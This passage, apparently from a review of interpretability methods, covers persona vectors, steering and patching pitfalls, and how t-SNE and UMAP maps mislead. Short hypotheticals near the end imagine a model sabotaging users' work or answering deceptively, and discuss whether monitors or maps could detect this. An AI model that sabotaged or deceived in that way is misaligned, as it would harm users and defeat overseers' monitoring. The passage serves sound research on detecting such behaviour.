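Some directions seem to track the same property across characters. Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, found one that tracks how much a model favours a task. As Beckmann and Butlin describe the result, projections in the default character were high for creative writing and low for writing a phishing email. When the model took on an evil persona, the same direction still tracked its preferences, and the projection for phishing was high. Because the direction measured the preferences of whichever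 character was active, a reading from the default Assistant wouldn't show what the model would favour in another role.

An evaluator could use the Assistant Axis to decide when to put less weight on other persona vectors. Researchers would first need to check that trait vectors change more as a model gets further from the Assistant end, which they could do by extracting the vectors again at several distances.

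### Personas and the question of minds

Beckmann and Butlin use this research to ask what should count as one mind, if language models give rise to minds at all. They think a strong candidate is the model as it runs in a single conversation. They draw two other candidates from persona research. A mind might last only while one persona is active, so a conversation in which the Assistant gives way to another character would contain two minds. Or every conversation in which a model adopts the same persona might belong to one mind.

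Their main reason for taking personas seriously is that a persona has fairly coherent values and beliefs, whereas a model's behaviour can change completely within one conversation. But they also object that a new persona still has access to what the model processed earlier in the conversation, much as a person whose character changes after a brain injury may keep their memories. This favours counting one mind per conversation. They add that separate conversations with the same persona share no such memories, which is a problem for treating those conversations as one mind.

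The view that one mind spans many conversations also depends on personas being distinct regions of activation space, with natural boundaries between them. PCA can't establish this by itself, because it produces components whether the data form clusters or a continuous cloud. Beckmann and Butlin call the evidence for a low-dimensional persona space "promising but still limited", since it comes from one study of 275 roles. For an "evil" region, they rely partly on a finding that training on bad medical advice and training on reckless sports advice shift models in similar directions. Drake and Eberstadt found low cosine similarities between such directions after rescaling, which weakens this evidence.

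## Steering and patching as tests of a direction

To test whether a network uses a direction to produce its behaviour, researchers change the model's activations along that direction and see what happens to the output, as Lu and colleagues did with the Assistant Axis. PCA can show only that activations vary along the direction, and a correlation can show only that the direction tracks a trait. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) note in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* that researchers often treat interventions on activations as the final test of whether a direction is meaningful.

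### Adding a direction or copying its value

Steering adds the direction to the activation:

new h = h + αv

where α sets the strength. Patching copies a value from one input, the source, into the model's processing of another, the base. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, explain it with landmarks. Suppose a researcher runs a model on "The Colosseum is in", saves the activation of one component, and inserts it while the model processes "The Eiffel Tower is in". If the answer changes from Paris to Rome, that component probably matters for recalling where landmarks are.

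Subspace patching copies only part of the activation. For a single direction v of length 1, it replaces the base's projection with the source's:

new h = h_base + (p_source − p_base)v

If the base is (3, 4), the source is (7, 1) and v is (1, 0), the result is (7, 4).

Steering and patching provide stronger evidence than correlation. If a model's evil answers happen to be long, a direction that tracks length will correlate with evil, but adding it should only make the answers longer. However, even when an intervention succeeds, another direction might have worked as well, and the network might not normally use this one.

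### Different steering vectors with the same effect

Suppose a network's output rises by 3 for every unit added to the first entry of an activation and doesn't depend on the second entry. Steering with (1, 0) and steering with (1, 5) both raise the output by 3, so nobody could tell from the output which vector the researcher had used. Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, prove a general version of this. For small changes,

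change in output ≈ αJv

where J is a table of how much each output score changes per unit change in each activation entry. If some vector v₀ has no effect, so that Jv₀ = 0, then v + v₀ steers exactly as v does. So does v plus any multiple of v₀, which makes infinitely many equivalent vectors.

The proof assumes that the network is smooth enough for the linear approximation, that the prompts are varied enough to bring out the trait, and that steering can affect the output. It also requires that v₀ exists, which isn't guaranteed. A language model has about 50,000 output scores and only a few thousand activation entries, so every direction could have some effect. J also changes from prompt to prompt, so a vector with no effect on one prompt may have an effect on another.

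Venkatesh and Kurapath argue that most directions have almost no effect in practice. Over 200 prompts, activations varied noticeably along only about 60 of 4,096 dimensions in a Llama model and at most 139 of 2,048 in a Qwen model. But 200 activations can vary along at most 199 dimensions, so if the researchers took one per prompt, they would have found no variation along most dimensions in any model this size. A direction may also affect the output even if activations don't vary along it. The researchers acknowledge that they did not directly check whether the directions with little variation are the ones with no effect.

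Their behavioural experiments covered five traits, including formality and truthfulness. For each trait, they averaged the activation differences over 50 pairs of prompts to get v. They then steered with v, and with v plus a random perpendicular vector, and used classifiers to score the outputs for 100 new prompts. The scores under the two kinds of steering differed on average by about 0.12 standard deviations for Llama and 0.13 for Qwen, below the 0.2 that the researchers consider negligible. In a later test on similar prompts, though, the difference reached about 0.7 for truthfulness and agreeableness, which they attribute to noisy classifiers.

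The researchers describe the perpendicular changes as nearly as effective as the original vector, v, but they only steered with perpendicular vectors added to all of v. The result therefore shows that adding them barely changed the trait scores, but doesn't show that they could replace v.

They also compared v with a vector they found by PCA. For sentiment in Llama, the two had a cosine of −0.54, so they pointed in largely opposite directions, yet the scores differed by only 0.19 standard deviations. This could happen if both vectors shared a small effective part and differed in a large part with no effect. It could also happen if neither vector changed sentiment much. Comparing each vector with no steering would test the second explanation.

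Adding the perpendicular vector v⊥, when it was as long as v, moved the models' raw next-token scores 54 to 105 percent as far as v itself had. Venkatesh and Kurapath emphasise that replacing v with a random vector moved the scores further, but we would expect that from geometry alone. The vectors v and v + v⊥ are one length of v apart, whereas v and an unrelated vector of the same length are about 1.41 lengths apart. We would therefore expect adding v⊥ to move the scores about 0.71 times as far as replacing v does. Qwen's ratios were close to this, at 0.67 to 0.73. Llama's were lower, at 0.47 to 0.68, so geometry doesn't fully explain Llama's results.

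Even so, the theorem undermines the common inference that a vector must be the model's representation of honesty if adding it makes the model more honest. Steering can still work, and the choice of direction still matters, because under the linear approximation all equivalent vectors share the part that affects the output, as (1, 0) and (1, 5) do.

This non-uniqueness matters most when someone uses a steering vector as a monitor. In the example, activations (2, 0) and (2, −4) produce the same output. Their dot products with (1, 0) are both 2, but their dot products with (1, 5) are 2 and −18. So a persona vector that steers a model successfully may still give unreliable readings.

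According to a conference abstract for *On the Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, extra assumptions such as sparsity can single out one vector. The full paper states that its experiments did not test this.

### A patch through an unused pathway

A direction can also change the output reliably while playing no part in the network's normal processing. For example, an activation might have two coordinates. Coordinate 1, which Makelov and colleagues call "causally disconnected", differs between inputs, but nothing later in the network depends on it. Coordinate 2, which they call "dormant", would change the output if it were nonzero, but it is 0 for every real input.

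Now patch along v = (1, 1)/√2 from the source (1, 0) into the base (−1, 0). The projections are 1/√2 and −1/√2, which differ by √2, so

new h = (−1, 0) + √2 × (1, 1)/√2 = (0, 1)

Patching along v changes coordinate 2 from 0 to 1, which changes the output. A researcher might conclude that the network stores the relevant information along v, although no real input changes the output this way. Patching coordinate 1 alone gives (1, 0), which has no effect, and patching coordinate 2 alone replaces 0 with 0. Copying the entire source activation also gives (1, 0) and leaves the output unchanged. A result is therefore suspect when patching along one direction changes the output but patching the whole activation doesn't.

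Makelov and colleagues found this pattern in GPT-2 Small. They used unfinished sentences that mention two people, such as Mary and John, and end with "John gave a bottle of milk to". The model usually supplies "Mary". Earlier research had traced how the model tracks whether the repeated name came first or second, and found that the MLP in layer 8, a block of 3,072 neurons, contributes little. These neurons pass only 768 numbers to the rest of the network, so at least 2,304 of their dimensions are disconnected.

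The researchers used distributed alignment search (DAS) to search for a direction in these neurons. DAS adjusts a direction until patching along it has the desired effect. They also ran DAS on the residual stream, the running total to which every layer adds its output. The table shows how much each patch reduced the model's preference for the correct name. A reduction of 100 percent would leave the model with no preference on average.

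| What they patched | Layer 8 neurons | Residual stream after layer 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Direction found by DAS | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| Same direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 127.5% |
| Whole activation | −8% | 123.6% |

For the neurons, most of the effect disappeared without the disconnected part, and copying the whole activation slightly strengthened the correct answer. The residual-stream direction passed both checks. (There, the "disconnected part" is whatever three important attention heads in later layers don't read.)

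As a null comparison, Makelov and colleagues also replaced the MLP's weights with random numbers of similar size. DAS found a direction with an even stronger effect, so a layer that had learned nothing seemed to contain the information. They recommend searching in the residual stream and checking directions by more than their effect on the output. *Decomposing Representation Space into Interpretable Subspaces with Unsupervised Learning* (2025) follows this advice and also chooses subspaces whose values are nearly independent, so that copying one is less likely to create an unnatural combination of values.

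### The reply from the developers of DAS

In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), who developed DAS, accept that this geometry is common but reject the word "illusion". They regard these directions as facts about how networks represent information.

One argument from Wu and colleagues uses a toy network that outputs its input x. Its hidden activation is (x, 0, x), and its output is twice the second unit plus the third, so the third unit appears to carry the signal. They removed the disconnected part of the third unit's direction and patched from an input of 5 into an input of 1. The output was 1.8 instead of 5, so a direction that seemed genuine failed the check.

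This figure depends on leaving the shortened direction unscaled. Makelov and colleagues rescale directions to length 1, which gives the correct output of 5. But the misleading direction, (1, 1, 0)/√2, then also gives 5, because only one direction in this network affects the output. The check can't identify the genuine direction here, with or without rescaling. Makelov and colleagues had noted that the distinction between genuine and misleading directions is artificial in the toy network, since rotating the axes makes the misleading direction look genuine.

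Wu and colleagues also note that the patch in layer 8 changed only 4.2 percent of GPT-2's answers, which they consider a failure to find anything. Their own studies often get far higher rates, for example about 85 percent. They warn that a large percentage reduction can be trivial. If a model's probability for one name falls from 0.505 to 0.5025, its preference halves but its answer stays the same. GPT-2's preference was much stronger, with average odds of about 33 to 1 in favour of the correct name. Reducing the log odds by 46.7 percent takes them to roughly 6 to 1, so several components with effects of that size could together change the answer.

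Their criticism of another experiment, on factual recall, is more convincing. Makelov and colleagues trained each direction on a single pair of facts and tested it on the same pair. A direction fitted this way may not work for any other facts, so its success is weak evidence of how the model stores facts. The experiment with names doesn't have this problem, because it was tested on new names, objects and sentence templates.

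The patch shows that the direction can influence the output, but it could mislead someone into concluding that layer 8 normally carries information about name order. The evidence is against that conclusion, and the two groups mostly agree on this. When Wu and colleagues repeated the search, their patches produced the intended answer 70 percent of the time in the residual stream and 4 percent in the MLP, and they concluded that the MLP holds hardly any of this information. The MLP could still contain two strong signals that cancel out, but the random-weights result makes that less plausible, because a search can find a direction that influences the output even where the network has learned nothing.

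### How often patches use hidden pathways

Patching can easily create activations that a network would never produce on normal inputs. If natural activations fill a circle of radius 1, copying the first coordinate of (1, 0) into (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which is outside the circle. Grant and colleagues found that three common methods, including DAS, produce such unnatural activations. These are harmless if the unnatural part doesn't affect the network's later computation, but they can also switch on a pathway that normal inputs never use.

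In *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, Liu and Chen (2026) planted hidden pathways in four language models with up to 7 billion parameters to find out when this happens. The pathways were inactive on all the test prompts, so the models behaved as before. They then used DAS to change which pronoun a model would choose after a sentence about, say, a king. When the pathways worked by pushing individual neurons outside their normal ranges, they supplied most of the effect in 81 to 100 percent of successful patches. On a grammar task, that share ranged from under 1 percent in GPT-2 to 76 percent in Qwen 2.5 7B. DAS can clearly exploit a hidden pathway if one exists and is easier to use than the normal one.

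Unmodified models gave more reassuring results. Liu and Chen forced later neurons back into their normal ranges and measured how much of a patch's effect disappeared. By this test, at most 0.8 percent of successful standard patches relied on abnormal activity. But when they barred DAS from the directions that carried the main signal, about 30 percent of the remaining successes on the grammar task in Qwen 2.5 7B seemed to depend on abnormal activity.

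The same test caught 80 to 94 percent of the misleading successes when planted pathways pushed single neurons out of range, but at most 2.6 percent when each neuron stayed in range and only the combination was unusual. Patches in ordinary models may therefore use such combinations more often than these results suggest. The danger also seems greater for directions optimised to change the output than for simple differences between averages, such as persona vectors.

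### Steering that works only on average

A steering vector can strengthen a trait on average while weakening it for many prompts. In *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors* (2024), Tan and colleagues found that the effect varied widely between inputs, and that some vectors stopped working after reasonable changes to the prompt. According to *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026), they tested versions of Llama 2 and Qwen, and steering had the opposite of the intended effect on a significant portion of inputs. This was partly because the models favoured certain answers, such as "A" over "B", even when the training examples were balanced. Traits that were easy to steer in one model were mostly easy to steer in the other, so success depended more on the dataset than on the model.

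*Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2025) compared vectors extracted with different types of prompt. All had the intended effect on average, but 29 to 43 percent of samples moved the wrong way. In the six datasets hardest to steer, about half did.

Each steering vector was an average of activation differences, and vectors worked better when those differences pointed in similar directions. For example, differences of (4, 1) and (4, −1) average to (4, 0), which resembles both, while (4, 1) and (−4, 1) average to (0, 1), which points in a very different direction from either. Researchers can check this agreement before steering, and low agreement is a reason to doubt that one direction represents the trait.

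### Controls for interventions

Analysts use several controls to rule out other explanations for a successful intervention:

| Control | Problem it can expose |
|---|---|
| Random or perpendicular directions of equal size | Any push of that size has the effect |
| Equally large directions for other concepts | The effect isn't specific to the named trait |
| Directions extracted from shuffled labels | The method produces a working direction from meaningless data |
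| Held-out prompts | The direction works only on the examples used to find it |
| Patching the full activation | The component doesn't normally carry the information |
| Measuring other behaviours | The direction changes more than its name suggests |

Activations are larger in some models than in others, so to keep steering comparable, *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?* (2026) sets steering strength as a fraction of the activation's length. It also requires that a direction for a contrasting concept reverse the effect and that random directions not produce it.

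A steering test needs more than one random direction as a control. In *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs* (2026), a random perpendicular direction changed the measured outcome by 6.6 and 7.8 percentage points at two steering strengths. The chosen direction had a much larger effect, moving the outcome 18 to 34 points away from the random control, but an analyst who assumed that random directions do nothing would have misjudged the size of that effect.

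A random direction can also be too weak a baseline. *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (2026) reports that a vector for a particular task had an effect of 0.544 in a Qwen model, compared with 0.175 for a random direction. Three other meaningful directions of the same size had larger effects, between 0.612 and 0.665, so the comparison with a random direction did not show that the effect was specific to the task vector. In a Llama model, the effect was more specific to the chosen direction.

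*How Far Can You Steer?* (2026) compared its steering vectors with three sets of controls: vectors of the same size, vectors derived from shuffled labels, and vectors that disrupted unrelated prompts as much as the real ones did. The real vectors had an average effect of 0.124, while the controls all stayed near zero. This is good evidence that the effect depends on the direction, but according to the paper, it doesn't show that the direction is a unique representation of the behaviour.

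Randomised controls need checking too. *SteerCheck* (2026) warns that they can remain partly aligned with the original direction. For instance, if every pair of examples produces nearly the same activation difference, randomly reversing some of the differences before averaging usually gives a vector along the same line, pointing either the same way as the original or the opposite way. Such a control may steer well because it still contains the original direction, which it was meant to exclude.

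Side effects show whether the name given to a direction is too narrow. *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* (2026) measures how each direction affects 67 behaviours on six sets of prompts, because a side effect can appear only on prompts where the behaviour could occur. In *SteeringSafety* (2025), 515 of 990 measured side effects were harmful, 343 beneficial and 132 zero. The harmful ones were also larger on average, making up 84.3 percent of the total when each change is squared.

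Stronger steering generally increases both the intended effect and the side effects, according to *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (2026). On the two models it covers, no activation steering method had a larger intended effect than ordinary prompting without also having larger side effects. A vector that makes a model more honest may therefore also change its tone, accuracy or willingness to refuse. An analyst who measures only honesty can't tell whether "honesty" is the right name for the vector.

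## Cluster maps made with t-SNE and UMAP

When researchers don't yet know what to look for, they often start with a two-dimensional map in which each dot stands for an activation, a conversation or some other item. They usually make the map with t-SNE, from 2008, or UMAP, from 2018. Both are good at showing which items are neighbours. Readers also tend to draw conclusions from the gaps between clusters, the sizes of clusters and the absence of stray dots, but these are much less reliable.

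### How t-SNE places the dots

t-SNE begins by turning distances in the original data into probabilities. For a point i, the probability that j is its neighbour is

p(j|i) = exp(−d_ij²/2σ_i²) / Σ_k exp(−d_ik²/2σ_i²)

where d_ij is the distance between the two points and the sum covers every point except i. If σ_i is 1 and the other points are at distances of 1, 2 and 5, their probabilities are 82 percent, 18 percent and 0.0005 percent.

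The width σ_i differs from point to point. The analyst sets a "perplexity" (the same quantity as a language model's perplexity), which is roughly the number of neighbours each point should have, and the algorithm adjusts σ_i until the point has about that many. Points in sparse regions get a larger σ_i than points in dense ones, so the map mostly loses differences in density. The algorithm then averages p(j|i) with p(i|j) and rescales the averages to get the values p_ij, which add up to 1 over all pairs.

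t-SNE then calculates a similar probability, q_ij, for each pair of dots on the page, in proportion to 1/(1 + e_ij²), where e_ij is the distance between them. This curve falls more slowly than the first one. When σ_i is 1, similarity drops to about a hundredth of its maximum at a distance of 3 in the original data, but at a distance of 10 on the page. Moderately distant points therefore move further apart, which leaves room for close neighbours but also widens the gaps between clusters.

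Finally, the algorithm moves the dots to reduce the mismatch between the two sets of probabilities:

cost = Σ p_ij log(p_ij/q_ij)

The p's and the q's each add up to 1, so subtracting p_ij and adding q_ij for every pair leaves the total loss unchanged and shows what each pair contributes. Suppose two close neighbours have a p of 0.001, and the map puts them so far apart that q is 100 times smaller. This adds about 0.0036 to the loss. Swapping the two values, which corresponds to putting two distant points close together, adds about 0.0009. If the factor is a million instead of 100, the first error adds about 13 times as much as the second. Minimizing the loss therefore tends to keep neighbours together but can leave large errors in the positions of distant points.

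The algorithm stops when no small movement of the dots would reduce the loss. Other arrangements may be as good or better, so a different starting layout can lead to a different map.

### How UMAP differs

UMAP starts by linking each point to its k nearest neighbours. Topos Institute's *Understanding UMAP* (2024) explains that the link to the nearest neighbour gets a weight of 1, and that all k weights add up to log₂k. When k is 4, the weights add up to 2, so the other three neighbours share a weight of 1. If two points link to each other with weights of 0.5 and 0.4, UMAP treats the weights as probabilities and calculates the chance that at least one link exists, which is 0.5 + 0.4 − 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.7.

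UMAP then arranges the dots so that linked points are close together. Its loss function explicitly penalizes putting unlinked points together, while t-SNE discourages this only indirectly, by making the q's add up to 1. *Reviewer #2* (2025) compares the two methods and concludes that they differ mainly in how they arrange the dots rather than in how they describe the original data.

UMAP's inventors warned that it tends to find structure in noise and may be a poor choice for anyone mainly interested in the overall arrangement of the data. The Topos Institute also notes that analysts may try several values of k and keep the picture they like best.

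### Different data, same map

A flat map can show at most three points at equal distances from one another, but the distances between random points become more alike as dimensions increase. In *t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably*, Bergam, Snoeck and Verma (2026) took 200 points, all the same distance apart, and changed the squared distances by about 1 percent. Different changes produced strikingly different t-SNE pictures. UMAP was just as unstable on the same data.

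They also prove that the strength of clustering can't always be inferred from a t-SNE map, because adding a constant C to every squared distance doesn't change the map. In the formula for p(j|i), the constant multiplies both the numerator and the denominator by exp(−C/2σ_i²), which cancels.

For example, if points in two clusters are 1 unit from members of their own cluster and 10 units from members of the other, the squared distances are 1 and 100. Adding 10,000 to both squared distances makes the distances about 100.0 and 100.5. The silhouette score, a common measure of cluster separation with a maximum of 1, falls from 0.9 to 0.005. But t-SNE can produce exactly the same map from either dataset, with the same wide gap between the clusters.

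Bergam and colleagues built an "impostor" of this kind from measurements of 2,638 blood cells. Its clusters were far less separated than those in the real data, but the two t-SNE maps were nearly indistinguishable. The two UMAP maps were also much the same, except that some clusters were in different positions.

The t-SNE map still showed each cell's nearest neighbours correctly, because the impostor kept the order of all the distances. Ignoring a constant can also help t-SNE recover real groups obscured by noise, since independent noise in thousands of measurements adds nearly the same amount to every squared distance. The wide gap is therefore some evidence that groups exist, but it doesn't show how different they are.

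A map can also hide clusters. Bergam and colleagues generated 400 points in two clusters in 2,000 dimensions, and t-SNE showed both clearly. When they added one point at the average position of all the others, the clusters disappeared from the map. In so many dimensions, the centre is closer to most points than they are to one another. If each coordinate has a standard deviation of 1, two members of the same cluster are typically about 63 units apart, but each is about 45 from its cluster's centre. The added point became the nearest neighbour of nearly every other point, and t-SNE pulled them all towards it. A single added point affected UMAP less, although several could still change the shapes of its clusters considerably.

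### Missing outliers

t-SNE is poorly suited to finding rare dangers, because it may not show strange cases as isolated dots. Every point's neighbour probabilities add up to 1, however far away the point is. An outlier a thousand units from everything else gets a very large σ_i, and the algorithm pulls it towards the points closest to it.

Bergam and colleagues prove that in a map of a large dataset, the gap between one point and all the others can't exceed about 3.3 times the width of the rest of the map, however far away that point was in the original data. In practice the gap was seldom more than 0.2 times that width, and some outliers ended up in the middle of the other points.

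They tested this on 5,050 card payments, 50 of them fraudulent. In the original 30 measurements, a flat boundary could separate any one fraudulent payment from all the legitimate ones. On the t-SNE map, the fraudulent payments were mixed in with the rest. A PCA plot kept most of them apart from the legitimate payments. However, in Tembine's tests on data from the same source, PCA lost much of the information a classifier needed to detect fraud.

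Suppose that 20 of 10,000 conversations show a model sabotaging its user's work. If the 20 have little in common, t-SNE will probably scatter them among the ordinary conversations they most resemble. If they closely resemble one another, they may form a small island. But with a perplexity of 50, the other 19 are too few neighbours for each one, so t-SNE has to link it to ordinary conversations too. Measuring each conversation's distance to its nearest neighbours in the original data would be a better way to find unusual ones.

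Experts disagree about using these maps to find outliers. Jeon, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Misusing t-SNE and UMAP for Visual Analytics*, rate both methods as more suitable than PCA for this task, partly because people in a study by Xia and colleagues found outliers most accurately on t-SNE and UMAP maps. The two sides may mean different things by "outlier". Jeon and colleagues include points that may not belong to the cluster their label suggests, which a neighbour map can show well. Bergam and colleagues mean points that are far from everything else. A new kind of dangerous behaviour could be either, so empty space around the clusters isn't evidence that the data contain nothing unusual.

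### Splitting continuous data

t-SNE can create false gaps even when the data is already two-dimensional. In *Assessing and improving reliability of neighbor embedding methods*, Liu, Ma and Zhong (2025) ran t-SNE on 500 points from two overlapping two-dimensional clouds. Leaving every point in place would have produced a perfect map, but t-SNE separated the clouds into two distinct clusters at a perplexity of 50 and broke them into many small fragments at a perplexity of 5.

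To find out why, the researchers kept the finished map fixed and added one new point to the data. They moved this point in a straight line from the centre of one cloud to the centre of the other, and calculated where t-SNE would put it at each step. Between 47 and 48 percent of the way along, its best position jumped from one cluster to the other. The loss was low in two places, one in each cluster, and high between them, so points from the overlap had to go to one side or the other. At the lower perplexity, the loss was low in many places, so points got stuck in small groups that didn't exist in the data.

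This analysis assumes that one extra point hardly affects the others. In tests on simulated data, photographs and cells, removing a point changed the map by about 3 to 7 percent. The assumption holds for typical points but fails for the central point that Bergam and colleagues deliberately placed.

Liu and colleagues used t-SNE to map features that an image classifier had computed from photographs. Some photographs were hard to classify, and the network's predictions for them were uncertain, but the map put them in well-separated clusters. Anyone judging by the map would have overestimated how well the network distinguished the categories.

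The researchers propose two scores for finding such points. The first measures how far a dot moves when its original data change moderately, and the second measures how sensitive the dot is to very small changes. High values of the first score identified many of the ambiguous photographs without labels. The second score helps analysts choose a perplexity high enough to avoid fragments.

### The 2024 dispute over human genetics

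In February 2024, geneticists argued publicly about false gaps between clusters on a UMAP map. The map appeared in *Genomic data in the All of Us Research Program* (2024), a *Nature* paper that described the genomes of 245,388 people in the United States. Participants formed distinct clusters that seemed to match racial and ethnic groups, and people soon shared the figure online as supposed proof of separate genetic races.

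The geneticist Ewan Birney warned that many readers would take such figures as evidence that race and genetics are closely aligned (Kozlov, 2024, *‘All of Us’ genetics chart stirs unease over controversial depiction of race*). Alexander Bick, a co-author of the paper that included the figure, admitted that it "fell short of our intended goal" but defended the analysis.

The map was misleading mainly because of how it placed people of mixed ancestry. Someone with half their ancestry from each of two populations will, on average, be genetically halfway between them, and a population with every degree of mixture forms a continuous gradient. UMAP isn't designed to preserve these intermediate positions. Gouveia, Meeks and colleagues (2025), in *Subcontinental Genetic Diversity in the All of Us Research Program*, reanalysed 230,016 of the genomes with PCA and other standard methods, and found gradients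 where the map had shown clusters. They also calculated that 93.4 percent of the genetic variance lay within racial and ethnic groups. This figure doesn't depend on any plot, so it is stronger evidence than another two-dimensional plot would be.

Gouveia and colleagues also used about ten times as many genetic variants as the original analysis, so UMAP wasn't the only change. *Biologists, stop putting UMAP plots in your papers* (Irizarry, 2024) compared UMAP and PCA more directly by applying both to the same public data. UMAP divided Puerto Ricans and African Americans into two clusters, with some members of each group in the other group's cluster. On the PCA plot, both groups were spread between the European and West African samples, with no clear break.

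### How often analysts misuse the maps

Jeon and colleagues reviewed 136 papers on visual data analysis to see whether researchers used mapping methods for suitable tasks. t-SNE appeared in 75 papers and UMAP in 31. The reviewers consider both methods suitable for finding neighbours, clusters and outliers, but not for judging distances between points or clusters, the separation of known classes, or cluster density. Papers that made these judgments often used t-SNE or UMAP anyway. About 44 percent of the papers gave no reason for their choice of method.

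The review shows that analysts often choose an unsuitable method, but it doesn't show how often this leads them to a false conclusion. The reviewers judged each paper by its method and task because almost none of the papers reported their settings. They also counted roughly half of the uses of PCA and MDS, a similar method, as misuse, so the problem isn't limited to t-SNE and UMAP.

Of the 12 researchers they interviewed, eight had adjusted settings by hand to get a clear or attractive picture, and four had done so without understanding what the settings did. Three used UMAP because they feared that reviewers would object to anything less familiar. Choosing settings for how the picture looks makes a published map weaker evidence than it seems. If an analyst tries 20 combinations of settings on data with no clusters and publishes the map with the clearest gaps, readers see only the map most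 likely to mislead them.

*A Critical Analysis of the Usage of Dimensionality Reduction in Four Domains* (2025) finds that researchers in other fields (biology, chemistry, physics and business) use PCA much more often than t-SNE or UMAP. It also finds that they often use two-dimensional plots to confirm hypotheses as well as to look for new ones, in ways that may produce false findings.

### Maps of language models

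*Beyond Accuracy* (2026) studied models that detect suicidal thoughts in text. It used sparse autoencoders to extract thousands of directions from the models' activations, then plotted them in UMAP maps, with one dot per direction. It compared maps of models trained on different datasets to see how extra training data affected the arrangement of directions related to suicide risk. The paper describes the maps as exploratory and says it didn't use them to define any structure.

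That is a sensible limit, but the researchers also write that the maps reveal patterns which "emerge naturally from the learned representations". Some patterns may come from UMAP instead. Comparing models is especially hard because two runs of UMAP on the same data can produce different layouts, and two sparse autoencoders trained on the same data can learn different directions. To show that the extra training data mattered, one would need to repeat both steps several times for each model and compare the angles between risk-related directions in the original space.

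Maps of text embeddings, the vectors a language model produces to represent whole passages, are easier to check when the right groups are already known. Bergam and colleagues mapped embeddings of 2,225 BBC news articles on five topics. Adding 220 specially placed vectors halved the map's silhouette score for the real topics. Adding 1,100 outliers did not have this effect, because t-SNE placed them in the existing clusters. An analyst without topic labels could therefore have missed the outliers, which made up a third of the data.

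No safety decision is publicly known to have rested on a t-SNE or UMAP map, but this is weak evidence that none has, since developers could use such maps internally without publishing them. Such a map could mislead a developer. Suppose a model's activations during honest and deceptive answers overlap, with averages only two standard deviations apart along the best direction. Even the best cut-off would then misclassify 16 percent of each kind. t-SNE could still show two separate islands by moving the uncertain cases into one or the other, as with the ambiguous photographs, and the developer might wrongly conclude that a monitor could reliably tell the two kinds of answer apart.

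A map can also hide a real difference. Imagine activations with 4,096 independent entries, each with a standard deviation of 1, in which deception shifts one entry by 6. A monitor that reads this entry would be right more than 99.8 percent of the time. But the squared distance between two activations of the same kind averages about 8,192, with a standard deviation of about 181, and deception adds only 36 to the average distance between a deceptive activation and an honest one. An activation's nearest neighbours would be only somewhat more likely to be of the same kind, so the map might show one mixed cloud. A developer who trusted it could give up on a monitor that would have worked. Training a simple classifier on the full activations and testing it on new examples would give the right answer in both cases.

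### What the maps are good for

Mathematicians have proved that t-SNE will show clusters in the data if they are round and well separated. In the study by Xia and colleagues, people identified clusters most accurately on t-SNE and UMAP maps. Despite the essay's title, Irizarry calls UMAP a powerful tool for exploration and shows that it separates images of handwritten digits into ten groups. This is hard or impossible to do with a linear method in two dimensions. Someone who maps a million conversations could likewise read the ones in a cluster and decide whether they belong together.

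Critics can misuse UMAP too. Irizarry revised the essay in February 2025, partly to make sure UMAP treated its input as distances, and credits Oskolkov with comments that improved the essay. Oskolkov's talk *Is UMAP accurate?* (2025) answers both fair and unfair criticism of the method. The essay's main demonstration still held after the revision. As a null comparison, Irizarry drew 100 points from a single normal distribution, which has no clusters, and UMAP separated them into groups. Running UMAP again on new points from the same distribution gave a different picture.

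### Checking a map

Analysts can run the same kind of null comparison on their own data. They generate points that have no groups but have the same number of dimensions and correlations as the real data, then map them with the same settings. If the resulting map has similar islands, the islands in the real map aren't evidence of groups.

Another check is to repeat the map with several random seeds and settings. A cluster that appears only once is probably false, but one that always appears may also be false, because every run uses the same method. Some experts recommend starting each run from a PCA layout, which can make the map more faithful to the data. Starting this way also makes the runs look more alike, so their agreement is weaker evidence that a cluster is real.

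It is better to look for clusters in the original data first and use the map only to display them. A clustering method that allowed for gradients would not have found clusters in the genetic data. But many clustering methods always return groups, so their results also need to be compared with results from data that has no clusters.

Neighbour-preservation scores measure how well a map keeps each point's nearest neighbours close to it, which is the map's main purpose. For example, an analyst might find that on average 6 of a point's 15 nearest neighbours in the original data are still among its 15 nearest on the map. With 10,000 points, a random map would keep about 0.02. So the map contains a lot of information about which points are neighbours, but on average 9 of the 15 dots closest to a given dot are not among its 15 nearest neighbours in the original data.

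Such scores don't measure whether clusters have the right shapes or positions. Gunaratne, Kobourov and Miller (2026), in *Class Angular Distortion Index for Dimensionality Reduction*, propose a measure for this. They take a point i from one class and two points, j and k, from another, and measure the angle at i between the lines to j and k. Then they measure the same angle on the map:

CADI = average of (cos θ_original − cos θ_map)²

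A score of 0 is perfect. If an angle is 60 degrees in the original data and 0 degrees on the map, the cosines are 0.5 and 1, and this triple contributes 0.25. When a map shrinks a widely spread class into a compact blob, many of these angles become too small and the score gets worse.

One test of the index used five hollow spheres, one inside another. UMAP drew five separate blobs, and the silhouette score ranked this map best even though it had lost the nesting. A measure that compares the centres of classes ranked a random scatter of dots best, because all five spheres have the same centre. The new index ranked a map that showed the nesting best. On gene data from 357 liver samples, it gave better scores to maps that correctly showed cancerous samples as more varied than healthy ones, whereas t-SNE had drawn two clusters of equal size. Across 19 datasets, it was the only measure that always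 ranked a random map last.

The method that usually scored highest on the index was one the researchers had designed to optimise it, so its high scores aren't independent evidence of quality. The index also requires class labels, and it doesn't always reflect how separate the classes are. Gunaratne and colleagues still recommend t-SNE and UMAP to people who only want to find or count clusters.

For safety work, a more serious limitation is that large classes dominate the average. With 9,900 ordinary conversations and 100 dangerous ones, only about 1 percent of the possible triples measure the shape of the dangerous class, so a map could badly distort the dangerous conversations and still get an excellent score. Gunaratne and colleagues note that the index can be split by pairs of classes, and an evaluator interested in rare dangers should look at the rare class's figure separately.

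## Principal component plots and simplified copies of networks

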